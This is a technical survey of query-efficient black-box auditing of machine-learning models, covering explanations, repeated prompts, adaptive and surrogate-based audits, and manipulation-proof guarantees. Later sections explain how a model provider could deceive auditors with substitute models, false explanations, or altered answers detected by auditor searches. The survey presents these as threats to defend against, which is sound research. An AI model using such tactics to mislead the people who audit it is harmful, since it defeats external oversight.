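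A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. If the model is linear, a single counterfactual is enough to show whether it is sensitive to a feature such as sex. Suppose a lender's model uses income, debt and sex, each scaled from 0 to 1, with women coded as 0 and men as 1. It refuses a woman at (0.40, 0.50, 0) and gives (0.46, 0.46, 0.02) as the counterfactual. The shortest route to the decision boundary meets it at a right angle, so the change of (0.06, −0.04, 0.02) is proportional to the model's weights, which are in the ratio 3 : −2 : 1. The weight on sex is not zero, so the model is sensitive to it.

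The counterfactual also lies almost exactly on the boundary, which puts the cut-off at 3 × 0.46 − 2 × 0.46 + 0.02 = 0.48. The regulator could therefore reconstruct the whole model from one answer. However, no real applicant has a value of 0.02 for sex. If the lender returned only realistic applicants, the nearest one might well be another woman, in which case the regulator would wrongly clear the model.

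Other explanations save fewer queries. An anchor is a box around the input where the model gives all or nearly all cases the same decision. In the worst case, it rules out only the models that the decision already rules out, so auditing a linear model takes about as many queries as it would without explanations. Typical anchors did better, and on the Adult data they more than halved the queries needed to learn the model to a given accuracy.

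For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the decision. The auditor changes one feature at a time to reach new branches until the suspect feature appears on a path. At worst, this takes about as many queries as the tree has nodes. On a tree of 1,030 nodes trained on credit data, this method took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing. But all the trees in the experiment used the suspect feature. To confirm that a tree does not use it, the auditor has to explore every path.

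These results assume that the provider is truthful. If the lender takes both its decisions and its explanations from a substitute model, the auditor cannot detect this from the replies. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can check them, but only by using more queries. A lender trying to hide the role of sex could return the nearest *woman* it would approve. In the example above, she is only about 4% further from the applicant than the true counterfactual. Submitting her application would only show that the lender approves her, so the auditor would have to find a closer approved case to expose the lie.

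Checking an anchor also takes many queries. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes 738 queries to verify, to within 5 percentage points, what share of the cases in one box get the same decision. Testing about 60 random pairs could find a feature that affects 5% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who suspects false anchors should ignore them and test random pairs.

Checking explanations is harder still for people who cannot choose the inputs, such as a group of applicants pooling the decisions and explanations they received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied explanations that describe the model only in a region around each case. They proved that the number of cases needed to check such explanations is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in each region, because several cases must fall in the same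 region to be compared. In one of their examples, any reasonably accurate linear explanation for certain cases covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. A regulator who can write applications that fall inside the region avoids this limit, but has to know which applications are realistic.

### Repeating a prompt or sending a new one

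A chat model's answers to the same health question can vary, so let p be the probability of an unsafe answer to a given prompt. If the auditor sends n random prompts K times each, the variance of the estimated unsafe rate is

(B + W/K) / n

Here B is the variance of p between prompts, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much answers to the same prompt vary. Miller derives this split from the law of total variance. Repeating prompts reduces only the W term, while adding new prompts reduces both terms. With a fixed total of 1,000 answers, n is 1,000/K and the variance is (K × B + W) / 1,000, which is smallest when K is 1.

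How much precision is lost by repeating prompts instead of using new ones depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. In the table below, both models give unsafe answers 2% of the time. The first has a 20% chance of an unsafe answer on one prompt in ten (B = 0.0036, W = 0.016). The second always fails on one prompt in fifty (B = 0.0196, W = 0). The table gives standard errors, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

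| How the auditor spends 1,000 answers | Occasional failures on many prompts | Certain failures on few prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 0.44 points | 0.44 points |
| 200 prompts, 5 times each | 0.58 points | 0.99 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 times each | 0.72 points | 1.40 points |

Repeats can be worthwhile if new prompts are expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the best number of repeats as

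K = √((W/B) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of one more answer))

Suppose a realistic health question takes 12 minutes to write and a doctor takes 3 minutes to judge each answer. For the model with occasional failures, the formula gives about four answers per question. In 50 hours, the auditor could cover 125 questions this way, with a standard error of 0.78 points. Asking 200 questions once each would take the same time and give a standard error of 0.99 points. For the model whose failures are certain, one answer per question is still best.

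The same researchers ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems. On about 80% of the problems, the five runs either all passed or all failed, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's margin of error by only 14%. They used a temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) of 0.3, lower than many evaluations use, and answers on other tasks may vary more. They also showed that counting a model's 495 runs as independent makes the margin of error for performance on new problems about half as wide as it should be.

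Answers also vary with the wording of a question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates this variance from the variance due to the choice of question and to repetition. When the budget is tight, *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends asking each question in at least three phrasings but advises against repeating the same phrasing.

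Miller warns against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness. The model then picks its most likely token each time, which changes the behaviour under audit. The model with occasional failures might never fail at that setting, even though 2% of the answers patients receive are unsafe. Some providers also no longer offer the choice. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another OpenAI forum thread, quotes an error message that rejects any value but the default, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the model ignores the setting.

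Repeats matter more to an auditor who is trying to work out the model's decision rule, because one misleading answer can rule out the correct model. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) handles random answers by sending every query many times and taking the majority. If q queries would be enough without noise, and each answer is wrong with probability ρ, repeating each query 8 × ln(q/d) / (1 − 2ρ)² times keeps the chance of any wrong majority below d. With 100 queries, 10% noise and d = 0.05, that is 95 repeats each, or 9,500 queries in all. This is a cautious upper bound, but an auditor limited to 1,000 queries could not send anywhere near that many.

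## Choosing each query in light of earlier answers

Suppose the lender approves everyone whose credit score is above a cut-off that the regulator doesn't know. Suppose also that the scores are scaled so that applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the cut-off is 0.4. The regulator can find it by bisection, which means always querying the midpoint of the range in which the cut-off could still lie. The lender approves an applicant at 0.5, so the cut-off is no higher than that. It refuses at 0.25 and 0.375, approves at 0.4375 and 0.40625, and refuses at 0.390625 and 0.3984375. After these seven queries, the cut-off must lie in an interval less than 0.01 long, and the approval rate must be between 59.4% and 60.2%. A regulator who counted approvals in a random sample would need about 9,200 queries to estimate that rate to within 1 point.

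Part of this saving comes from knowing that there is a single cut-off. A regulator who knows this can also draw applicants at random and compare the highest refused score with the lowest approved one. After about 475 random queries, there is a 95% chance that the two scores are within 0.01 of each other. Assuming a single cut-off therefore cuts the number of queries by a factor of about 20, and choosing each query in light of earlier answers cuts it by a further factor of about 70.

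Bisection doesn't reveal when the assumption is wrong. Suppose the lender also refuses everyone between 0.8 and 0.9. The seven queries and their answers would be the same, and the regulator would report an approval rate of 60% when the true rate is 50%. A random sample of 475 applicants would include about 48 in that band, and their refusals would reveal the mistake.

Noisy answers also make bisection take more queries. If 10% of answers are wrong at random, the majority-vote rule from the previous section requires asking each query 62 times, for a total of 434 queries instead of seven.

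### Keeping track of the remaining models

Yan and Zhang extend the idea behind bisection to any finite hypothesis class. The auditor tracks the version space, V, the set of models in the class that agree with every answer so far. In the example above, V contains all the cut-offs in the remaining interval. The diameter of V is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the audited property among its models. An auditor who will accept an error of ε can stop as soon as the diameter is at most 2ε and report the midpoint of those two values, because no remaining model's value is further than ε from it. Computing the property of a candidate model takes no queries, since the auditor is assumed to know the population of applicants.

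The auditor still has to decide which query to send. Yan and Zhang define the cost of a version space as the number of further queries it requires in the worst case:

Cost(V) = 0, if the diameter of V is at most 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of [ max over y of Cost(V[x, y]) ], otherwise

Here V[x, y] is the set of models in V that give answer y to input x. The formula describes a game in which the auditor picks an input and an opponent picks whichever possible answer leaves the auditor the most work.

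Suppose the regulator knows how the lender treats everyone except three types of men, who make up 20%, 1% and 1% of male applicants. The lender either approves or refuses all the men of a given type, so there are eight candidate models, and their demographic parity gaps span 22 points. The regulator wants to know the gap to within 1 point, which means reducing the diameter to 2 points. One query about the common type is enough, whatever the answer. Starting with one of the rare types would leave a diameter of 21 points. Identifying the model would take three queries, but the regulator doesn't need to know how the lender treats the rare types.

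Yan and Zhang's minimax algorithm always sends the query that achieves the minimum in the formula. It never uses more than Cost(H) queries, where H is the whole hypothesis class. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries.

They also compare this cost with that of an older strategy called CAL, which draws random inputs but queries only those on which the remaining models disagree. Up to a constant factor, Cost(H) is never more than

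θ × ln|H| × ln(1/ε)

where |H| is the number of models in the class. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how large a share of inputs the models close to the true one can disagree about. For a single cut-off it is 2, so the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. For less convenient classes it can be as large as 1/ε.

### Why the best algorithm is impractical

To choose its first query, the minimax algorithm has to consider every input, both possible answers and every way the audit could continue. With 1,000 candidate applications, a brute-force search seven queries deep has about 10²³ branches. Cleverer programming is unlikely to help. Yan and Zhang prove that no efficient algorithm can approximate the number of queries needed in the worst case to within a factor of 0.3 × ln|H|, unless computers can solve every problem in the class NP in slightly more than polynomial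 time, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Their practical alternative relies on two standard tools, which they call oracles. One is a learning algorithm that makes a limited number of mistakes before it finds the right model. The other is an optimiser that searches the hypothesis class for a model that fits given answers. The audit proceeds as follows:

1. The learning algorithm guesses the deployed model from the answers so far.
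2. The optimiser finds two models that agree with the guess on a list of planned queries. One has the highest possible gap and the other the lowest.
3. If the two gaps differ by more than 2ε, the auditor adds inputs on which either model disagrees with the guess to the list, and returns to step 2.
4. Otherwise the auditor sends the planned queries. If every answer matches the guess, the audit ends with the midpoint of the two gaps. If not, the auditor returns to step 1 with the new answers.

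If the learning algorithm guesses by majority vote among the remaining models, each wrong guess eliminates at least half of them, so it can make at most 20 wrong guesses on a class of a million models. The guarantee on queries is much weaker, because it multiplies Cost(H) by the number of wrong guesses and by two logarithmic factors. With a million models, 1,000 possible applications and a 5% chance of failure, the factors other than Cost(H) multiply to about 2,700, so an audit that ideally needs ten queries has a guarantee no better than 27,000 queries.

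In experiments, the algorithm did better than its guarantee. Yan and Zhang audited logistic regression models trained on COMPAS, a US dataset on reoffending, and on a dataset of student performance, with budgets of 20 to 120 queries. At every budget, their algorithm left a version space with a smaller diameter than CAL or random sampling did. On average estimation error, one of the two adaptive methods usually beat random sampling, but which one depended on the budget.

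### Estimating a property without learning the model

An auditor could also learn the whole model and then compute the property from the copy. If the copy differs from the deployed model on a share α of applicants, the copy's gap is wrong by at most α/p, where p is the smaller group's share of the population. For instance, if women make up 40% of applicants, a copy that is wrong about 2% of all applicants gives the gap to within 5 percentage points. The audit may not require learning the model this well, as the example with three types of men showed.

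Random sampling can estimate a property while revealing almost nothing about inputs outside the sample. Yan and Zhang illustrate this with a lender that refuses everyone in one group, while the other group contains n equally common types of applicant. The hypothesis class includes every possible way of deciding the n types. By Hoeffding's inequality, 24 random queries are enough to estimate the gap in approval rates to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence, however large n is. A deterministic method may need more than n/2 queries. If about half the types have been queried and the lender has refused them all, it could still approve any number of the others, so the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 50 points.

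Cost(H), a limit for deterministic methods, can therefore greatly exceed the number of queries a randomised audit needs. But the extra queries make the estimate manipulation-proof, meaning it remains valid after the kind of model switch described in the first section.

Some other questions about models can also be answered with less data than learning requires. Property testing checks whether a model belongs to a given class or is far from every model in it. Yan and Zhang list several classes, including decision trees and linear classifiers, for which this can take fewer queries than learning. An auditor could in principle divide the possible gaps into narrow bands and test, for each band, whether the model is one of those in the class whose gap falls within it, but Yan and Zhang knew of no tester that could do this. Interactive verification checks whether a model's error is close to the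 lowest that its class allows. According to Yan and Zhang's summary of Goldwasser and colleagues (2021), this takes less data than learning for some classes and just as much for others.

### Linear models and the limit for richer ones

Yan and Zhang work out how many queries an audit needs when the model is linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of d features with a cut-off. They assume that each group's features follow a normal distribution that the auditor knows. The auditor can then rescale the features to be uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, so that a group's approval rate depends only on the distance r from its average member to the decision boundary and on which side of the boundary that member falls.

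The auditor starts from the average member, changes one feature at a time, and uses bisection to find the distance mᵢ at which the decision flips. These distances give r:

1/r² = 1/m₁² + … + 1/m_d²

Suppose there are two features, the model approves the average man, and the decision flips at a distance of 0.5 along one feature and 1 along the other. Then r is 0.447, and a table of the normal distribution gives an approval rate of 67% for men. The auditor does the same for women and subtracts one rate from the other.

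The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of features but hardly depends on the accuracy. For a 20-feature model, the table compares the algorithm's total, calculated from its steps, with the total for random sampling at 95% confidence, calculated using the normal approximation.

| Accuracy of the gap | Bisection on each feature | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points | 1,082 | 1,538 |
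| Within 1 point | 1,242 | 38,416 |

The regulator could not complete either audit with its budget of 1,000 queries. The algorithm also sends unrealistic inputs. In the 5-point audit, it queries points up to 60,000 standard deviations from the average applicant to test whether a feature matters at all. A lender's application form would reject these values, so a real auditor would have to search a narrower range and lose the guarantee.

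An auditor can use bisection or random sampling, whichever needs fewer queries, and so needs about min(d, 1/ε²) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Yan and Zhang prove that every method, including randomised ones, needs at least about this many. Bisection needs far fewer queries than random sampling for a precise audit of a model with few features, but random sampling is about as good as any other method for a rough audit of a model with thousands of features.

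They prove a similar limit for hypothesis classes in general. It depends on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear models, d is one more than the number of features, and for large neural networks it is very large. If d is at least 1,600 and ε is at most 2.5 points, then any auditing method limited to some constant multiple of min(d, 1/ε²) queries will, for some population and model, miss by more than ε at least one time in eight. So when d is much larger than 1/ε², random sampling is close to optimal in the worst case.

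### Auditing a language model through small surrogates

An auditor may still need fewer queries for a particular language model than the limit for rich classes suggests, because real models and populations may be easier than the worst case. But the auditor cannot list every model that a commercial language model might be. In Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), a method from Hartmann and colleagues, the auditor instead trains a surrogate model to imitate the deployed one. The surrogate is BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters.

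BAFA estimates how much better a model ranks cases from one group than from another. For each group, the area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a hateful comment, than to a randomly chosen negative one. The audited property is the difference between the two groups' AUCs. An audit works like this:

1. The auditor queries a few items from each group, some positive and some negative.
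2. The auditor trains two surrogates to match the deployed model's scores to within 0.01 on every item queried so far. The training pushes one towards the largest possible AUC difference and the other towards the smallest.
3. The two differences form an interval, and its midpoint is the estimate.
4. The auditor queries the 16 items on which the surrogates' scores differ most, with an adjustment to keep the mix of groups and labels close to that of the whole pool. The audit then returns to step 2.

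Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two pools of about 50,000 items. For CivilComments, which contains public comments on news sites, they built a hate speech classifier and deliberately biased it until the AUC difference was about 0.14. For Bias-in-Bios, which contains short biographies, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to produce confidence scores for whether each person worked in a given occupation. The AUC for separating professors from everyone else differed by only about 0.02 to 0.045 between men and women.

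The table gives the number of queries needed to bring the average error over 20 runs below a target. The middle column is for a method that uses BAFA's surrogates but draws items by stratified sampling, which separates the effect of the surrogates from the effect of BAFA's choice of queries.

| Pool and target error | Stratified sampling | Surrogates, random queries | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
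| CivilComments, 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Bias-in-Bios, 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Bias-in-Bios, 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

For the stricter target, BAFA used 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling on CivilComments and five times fewer on Bias-in-Bios. Most of the saving came from the surrogates, which cut the number of queries on CivilComments by a factor of 13. Choosing the queries cut it by a further factor of about three. The total saving is uncertain because the 95% interval for stratified sampling's 5,956 queries runs from 1,268 to 7,652.

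The savings were smaller at the looser target. The Bias-in-Bios result at that target means little because the true difference was below 0.05, so an auditor who guessed zero without sending any queries would also have met it. On this pool, BAFA's average error after 100 queries was 0.098, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling, and BAFA became more accurate only later.

Hartmann and colleagues could tell when the error fell below the target because they knew the true difference. A real auditor would have to rely on BAFA's interval. On CivilComments, the interval contained the true value in at least 95% of rounds. On Bias-in-Bios, it did so in only 33% to 37%, probably because BERT approximates GPT-4.1-mini poorly. The interval missed by about 0.01 on average, which is small in absolute terms but roughly a fifth to a half of the true difference. Hartmann and colleagues say that the interval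 is not a guarantee when the surrogate and the deployed model have different architectures.

BAFA uses fewer queries but more computing time. A full run of about 1,200 queries took four to six hours on a high-end graphics processor. At the prices in the first section, the about 5,800 queries that BAFA saved on CivilComments would cost less than $10 on any of the five moderation services. The method is therefore more useful where rate limits, privacy rules or the risk of being noticed restrict the number of queries.

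It also needs the group and ground-truth label of every item in the pool. These labels are available for comments that people have already marked as hateful or harmless. For the health chatbot, the label is a doctor's verdict on the model's answer, so it doesn't exist until the model has replied.

### Auditing without a hypothesis class

Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, take an approach that doesn't require the auditor to know what type of model the provider uses. It relies on the fact that any yes-or-no rule is a weighted sum of simple patterns. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job (x₁) or a guarantor (x₂). If +1 stands for "yes" or "approve" and −1 for "no" or "refuse", the rule is

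h(x) = 0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁x₂

The four weights are called Fourier coefficients. When all combinations of features are equally common, each coefficient is the average value of the model's decision times the corresponding product of features, so the auditor can estimate it from queries. For other populations, the method adjusts the products to fit the population. The squares of the coefficients always add to 1.

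A form with 20 yes-or-no fields has more than a million coefficients, but a few large ones may account for most of the model's behaviour. To find them, the auditor splits the coefficients into those that involve the first field and those that don't, and uses queries to estimate the sum of squares in each set. The auditor discards any set whose sum is below a threshold, splits the remaining sets by the second field, and so on. With a threshold of 0.05, at most 20 sets can remain after each round.

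The coefficients are well suited to measuring robustness, which is how often small changes to an application change the decision. If each field has a 10% chance of flipping, the share of decisions that change is

(1 − Σ 0.8^|S| × c(S)²) / 2

where c(S) is the coefficient for a set of fields S, and |S| is the number of fields in it. For the rule above, this gives 9.5%. Ajarra and colleagues prove that their method can estimate robustness with a number of queries that grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for random sampling. The same holds for individual fairness, which concerns how often similar people get different decisions.

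Their bound for the demographic parity gap grows as 1/ε², as it does for random sampling, but their experiments show smaller errors. On logistic regression models, the average error in the gap was 0.6 points on COMPAS and 3 points on student data, compared with 7.7 and 13.2 points for random sampling. Both methods did badly on a dataset about drug use, with errors of 22 and 25 points.

These comparisons probably overstate the Fourier method's advantage, because the errors for random sampling are surprisingly large. In one robustness test with 1,000 samples from COMPAS, random sampling was off by 33 points and the Fourier method by 8. Even if those samples formed only 500 pairs of original and altered cases, chance alone would rarely cause an error above 5 points, so the two methods may have been estimating different quantities.

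### Comparing people from several groups

An auditor can also avoid learning the whole model by learning only how it treats one group relative to another. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, do this with cross-group queries, which each contain one person from every group. The provider returns only the differences between the model's decisions for these people. For one man and one woman, the reply is 1 if the lender approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 if it treats them alike. With four groups, each reply contains six differences, one for each pair of groups.

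The average difference in model output between two groups is their demographic parity gap, however the auditor pairs their members. A bias probe is a function that predicts the reply to any cross-group query. The auditor starts with the probes for all models in the hypothesis class and draws cross-group queries at random. The auditor skips a query if all remaining probes predict the same reply. Otherwise, the auditor sends it and discards the probes that predicted wrongly. Any probe that remains at the end gives an estimate of the gaps.

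How many queries this takes depends on how many cases the auditor may have to check one by one. The previous section gave an extreme example, in which each of a million models refuses a different applicant. The same problem can arise with a linear model that uses only two features. If the applicants lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others, so an auditor who can query only those applicants may have to query every one. Learning theorists call the largest number of cases that can be arranged like this the star number, and for linear models it is infinite.

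Ajarra and Basu define an analogue of the star number, s, for differences between groups. They prove that s is finite in some audits where the star number of the models is infinite, so learning the differences takes far fewer queries than learning the model. Their method needs at most min(s, D/ε) queries, up to logarithmic factors. Here D measures the richness of the set of probes, much as the VC dimension does for models, and ε is the share of cross-group queries that the final probe may get wrong.

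In an experiment on COMPAS with two groups and a linear model, the error in the gap was 0.0000213, compared with 0.000046 for Yan and Zhang's method. The difference is less than 0.003 percentage points, which is too small to matter in an audit. The experiments also favoured methods that learn from a hypothesis class, because the auditor chose from a finite list of candidates. An audit that reconstructed the model could have essentially no error when it found the right candidate.

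The probes may be more useful for showing where a gap comes from. The auditor can average the predicted differences over people with particular characteristics, and on COMPAS this indicated larger racial disparities among people with several previous arrests. The provider also discloses less about the model than it would by returning individual decisions, which might make it more willing to cooperate. But ordinary interfaces return decisions rather than differences, so the auditor would need a special interface or have to query each person separately. With four groups, 1,000 cross-group queries would then require 4,000 ordinary ones.

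## When the provider can change the model

If the lender retrains its model after the audit, the 11-point gap the regulator measured may no longer hold. The regulator can resend the same 1,000 applications and compare the decisions, so suppose the lender may switch only to a model that makes the same 1,000 decisions. How far could the gap still move?

Yan and Zhang introduced this problem. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, describe it as a game in three stages:

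1. Before the audit, the provider tells the auditor which hypothesis class its model belongs to, such as decision trees of a certain depth.
2. The auditor sends a set of queries, S, and may choose each one in light of earlier answers.
3. After the audit, the provider may switch to any model in the class that gives the same answers on S.

The models available in the third stage make up the version space. An estimate is manipulation-proof to within ε if every model in the version space has a gap within ε of the estimate. The diameter of the version space is the difference between the largest and smallest gaps of its models. The auditor can give a manipulation-proof estimate only if this diameter is at most 2ε.

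For a simple class, this guarantee may require no extra queries. In the bisection example, seven queries placed the lender's approval rate between 59.4% and 60.2%. Any later model that has a single cut-off and gives the same answers to those seven queries will also have an approval rate in that range.

### An accurate estimate that may not last

In the previous section's example, a lender refuses everyone in one group, such as women, and can treat each type of man however it likes. If there are 1,000 equally common types of men, the gap is the share of those types that the lender approves.

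If the auditor queries 24 randomly chosen types and the lender refuses them all, the auditor estimates a gap of zero, which is probably within 25 points of the current gap. But the lender could later approve the other 976 types without contradicting any of its answers, which would make the gap 97.6 points. Even after 500 refusals, the lender could move the gap by 50 points.

Each query settles the treatment of one type, so it narrows the possible range by only 0.1 points. To get an estimate that is manipulation-proof to within 5 points, the auditor has to query 900 of the 1,000 types. With a million types, the auditor would have to query 900,000, though 738 random queries would still be enough to estimate the current gap to within 5 points at 95% confidence.

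The best estimate of the current gap may also differ from the best manipulation-proof estimate. If the lender approves 150 of 500 randomly chosen types, the natural estimate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The lender's later models could approve anywhere from 15% to 65% of all types. The midpoint, 40%, is at most 25 points off for any of these models, but it is a worse estimate than 30% for the current model.

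### Models that can fit any answers

Godinot and colleagues prove that the same problem affects any class that can produce every possible set of decisions. For such a class, the diameter is

2 − (share of men queried + share of women queried)

where 2 stands for the full range of 200 points, from a gap of −100 to one of +100.

Suppose the regulator's pool contains 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and it has queried 500 of each. The formula gives a range of 1.8, or 180 points. A later model could approve all the remaining men and refuse all the remaining women, for a gap of 91.1 points, or do the reverse, for a gap of −88.9 points. To reduce the range to 10 points, the regulator would have to query 95% of each group.

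The formula depends on neither the lender's answers nor which applicants the auditor picks within each group. When every set of decisions is possible, learning that the lender approves one man doesn't help predict how it would treat another, however similar, so the auditor can't use earlier answers to choose better queries. The auditor can choose how many men and women to query, but a random sample can have the same split, so no strategy can beat random sampling on this guarantee.

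An auditor who doesn't know the provider's hypothesis class can't do better than random sampling either, because they can't exclude any set of decisions. Knowing the class may still not be enough to do better.

Godinot and colleagues study models with limited flexibility using a "dictionary", a model that stores decisions for a fixed number of cases and returns a default answer for all others. Suppose the pool has 300 women and 700 men, and the model refuses anyone for whom it has no stored decision. The auditor randomly queries 90 women and 210 men, and the model refuses them all.

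- If the dictionary can store 50 cases, a later model could approve 50 more women (17% of all women) or 50 more men (7% of all men). The gap can vary over a range of about 24 points.
- If it can store 500 cases, a later model could approve all 210 remaining women or all 490 remaining men, which is 70% of either group. The range is 140 points, the same as for a model with no limit at all.

Real models generalise better than a dictionary, but many can also memorise. Godinot and colleagues extend their argument to large models that can fit any set of answers the size of an audit and still follow a general pattern on other inputs.

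They also tested about 500 versions of four common model types on COMPAS, the student performance data and Adult. They measured each version's capacity by assigning random labels to some cases and checking how well the best-fitting model could match them. A capacity of 0 means the model matches the labels no better than chance, and 1 means it can match any labels perfectly. They calculated the average diameter after a random audit of a tenth of the data.

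The diameter rose with capacity on all three datasets. On Adult and the student data, the most flexible versions brought it close to the theoretical maximum. The effect was weaker on COMPAS, where no version had a capacity above about 0.2.

The versions that predicted best on new cases were usually not the most flexible ones. On COMPAS and Adult, the best-predicting versions had diameters close to zero, so a provider that only wants an accurate model may well choose one that is easy to audit. The auditor can't rely on this, however, because in ten of the twelve combinations of model type and dataset, the accuracy of the hardest version to audit was less than 1 percentage point below that of the best one.

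### Why adaptive audits can still save queries

These results are compatible with BAFA's large savings over stratified sampling. Hartmann and colleagues measured BAFA's average error on one fixed model. A hate speech classifier tends to give similar comments similar scores, and a surrogate can learn that pattern from a few answers. The theorem covers every model that could replace the current one, including those that treat unqueried cases completely differently, but these possible replacements don't affect the accuracy of BAFA's estimate for the current model.

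That estimate can be accurate even before the surrogates are good copies. In Hartmann and colleagues' experiments, the surrogates needed roughly 500 to 750 queries to imitate the deployed model reliably. BAFA can work with fewer queries because it uses the surrogates mainly to rank items for the next query.

BAFA's interval runs between the most extreme surrogates that match the model's answers. It would cover a future model only if that model behaved like one of these surrogates. A provider can replace its model with something quite different, so the interval is not a manipulation-proof guarantee. Hartmann and colleagues limit it to a single snapshot in time.

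An adaptive audit may be a good way to measure today's gap with few queries. But for a certificate to remain valid after any update that leaves the model's answers to those queries unchanged, either the provider must keep the model within a simple hypothesis class or the auditor must query most of the population.

### Allowing ordinary updates

Ajarra and Basu (2026) argue in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that the manipulation-proof condition is too restrictive. If the audit queries are enough to determine the model, a lender that must keep giving the same answers to those queries can hardly change the model, even when the economy shifts and the model stops working well.

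One proposal is to let the new model give different answers as long as the gap stays the same. The lender declares which class its next model will come from, and the auditor uses the current model's answers to find models in that class with the same gap. In a weak audit, the auditor finds one such model. In a strong audit, the auditor finds all of them and gives the lender the list to choose from.

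Their bound for a weak audit of a class of a million models, with an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, is on the order of 136,000 answers. Many of these answers are needed because the auditor knows the population only through the sample and has to estimate every candidate model's gap from it. An auditor with plenty of realistic applications could run the candidates on those without querying the lender. The auditor would then need queries only to estimate the current gap, at most 1,476 per group by Hoeffding's inequality.

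For infinite classes, the number of answers needed depends on what Ajarra and Basu call the SP dimension (for "statistical parity"). It resembles the VC dimension but counts only differences in how models can treat the two groups, so it is never larger. For linear models with two features, the VC dimension is 3 and the SP dimension is about 2.3, so the reduction in answers is modest. No number of answers is enough to audit a class with infinite VC dimension this way.

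In experiments, the original model was a logistic regression and the lender's next model was either a small neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 answers, the error in the gap was 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on the student data. Ajarra and Basu tested a finite selection of candidate models rather than the whole class. A regulator using this approach would also have to check that the lender deployed a model from the approved list.

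### When the auditor gets different answers

All these guarantees assume that the provider answers consistently and treats the auditor like any other user. Consistency is a reasonable assumption for the lender's model, which should give the same application the same decision each time. A chat model can answer the same prompt differently even when the model has not changed, so one different reply is not evidence of a new model. Distinguishing a model change from this ordinary variation requires a statistical test, which a later section covers.

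An audit can also mislead when the provider treats the auditor like any other user. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. The regulators' searches then made the platform look cleaner than systematic filtering would have. The paper also mentions a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. Even an unintentional change like this can make the results unrepresentative.

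A small number of unrepresentative answers can reverse a verdict. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues show that the minimum number needed is the gap minus the tolerance, multiplied by the size of the smaller group in the sample. For the regulator's 11-point gap, a 5-point tolerance and 500 people per group, that is 0.06 × 500 = 30 answers out of 1,000.

More queries don't solve this problem, because they only measure more precisely how the provider answers auditors. In their 2023 work on dedicated audit interfaces, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore separate whether a provider is honest from whether its model is fair. A provider with a fair model can still give the auditor false answers.

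### Checking answers against outside information

To test whether the provider is honest, the auditor needs information from outside the audit, such as the decisions that ordinary users receive. Suppose 300 randomly chosen applicants share their applications and the lender's decisions with the regulator. The regulator submits the same applications through the audit interface, and all 300 decisions match. The regulator can then be 95% confident that the lender treats fewer than 1% of applicants differently in the audit. In that case, if half the applicants are men and half are women, the gap that real applicants face is within 2 percentage points of the gap on the audit interface, before allowing for sampling error in the audit.

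This reasoning requires a random sample of applicants, and volunteers may not be one. It also fails if the lender can tell the 300 check applications from the others.

If no user decisions are available, the auditor may be able to use ground-truth labels instead. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that a competent model should mostly agree with the right answers. The auditor collects a labelled dataset for the audit and becomes suspicious if the provider's answers disagree with the labels too often.

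Suppose the labels show that 60% of 500 men and 50% of 500 women would repay. Any answers that approve both groups at the same rate must disagree with at least 50 of the 1,000 labels. If honest models always made fewer than 50 mistakes, the auditor could detect every provider that had altered its answers to remove the gap in approval rates completely. But honest models often make more than that. In tests by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, models that predicted credit card defaults were wrong in about 18% of cases, which would be about 180 mistakes here. An auditor who tolerates that many may not notice a few dozen altered answers.

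The labels also offer no protection if they show no gap between the groups, because a model could then have equal approval rates and perfect accuracy. They don't help either if the provider knows exactly which models the auditor would accept as honest and at least one of those models has no gap, because the provider could give that model's answers. The auditor therefore has to keep the dataset private.

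Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive a formula for the chance of detection, but they assume that all models the auditor considers plausible are equally likely. In experiments, they predicted employment from census data and attributes such as smiling from photographs of celebrities. They set the tolerated error rate to that of the most accurate model they could train, and measured how large a change in the gap could go undetected.

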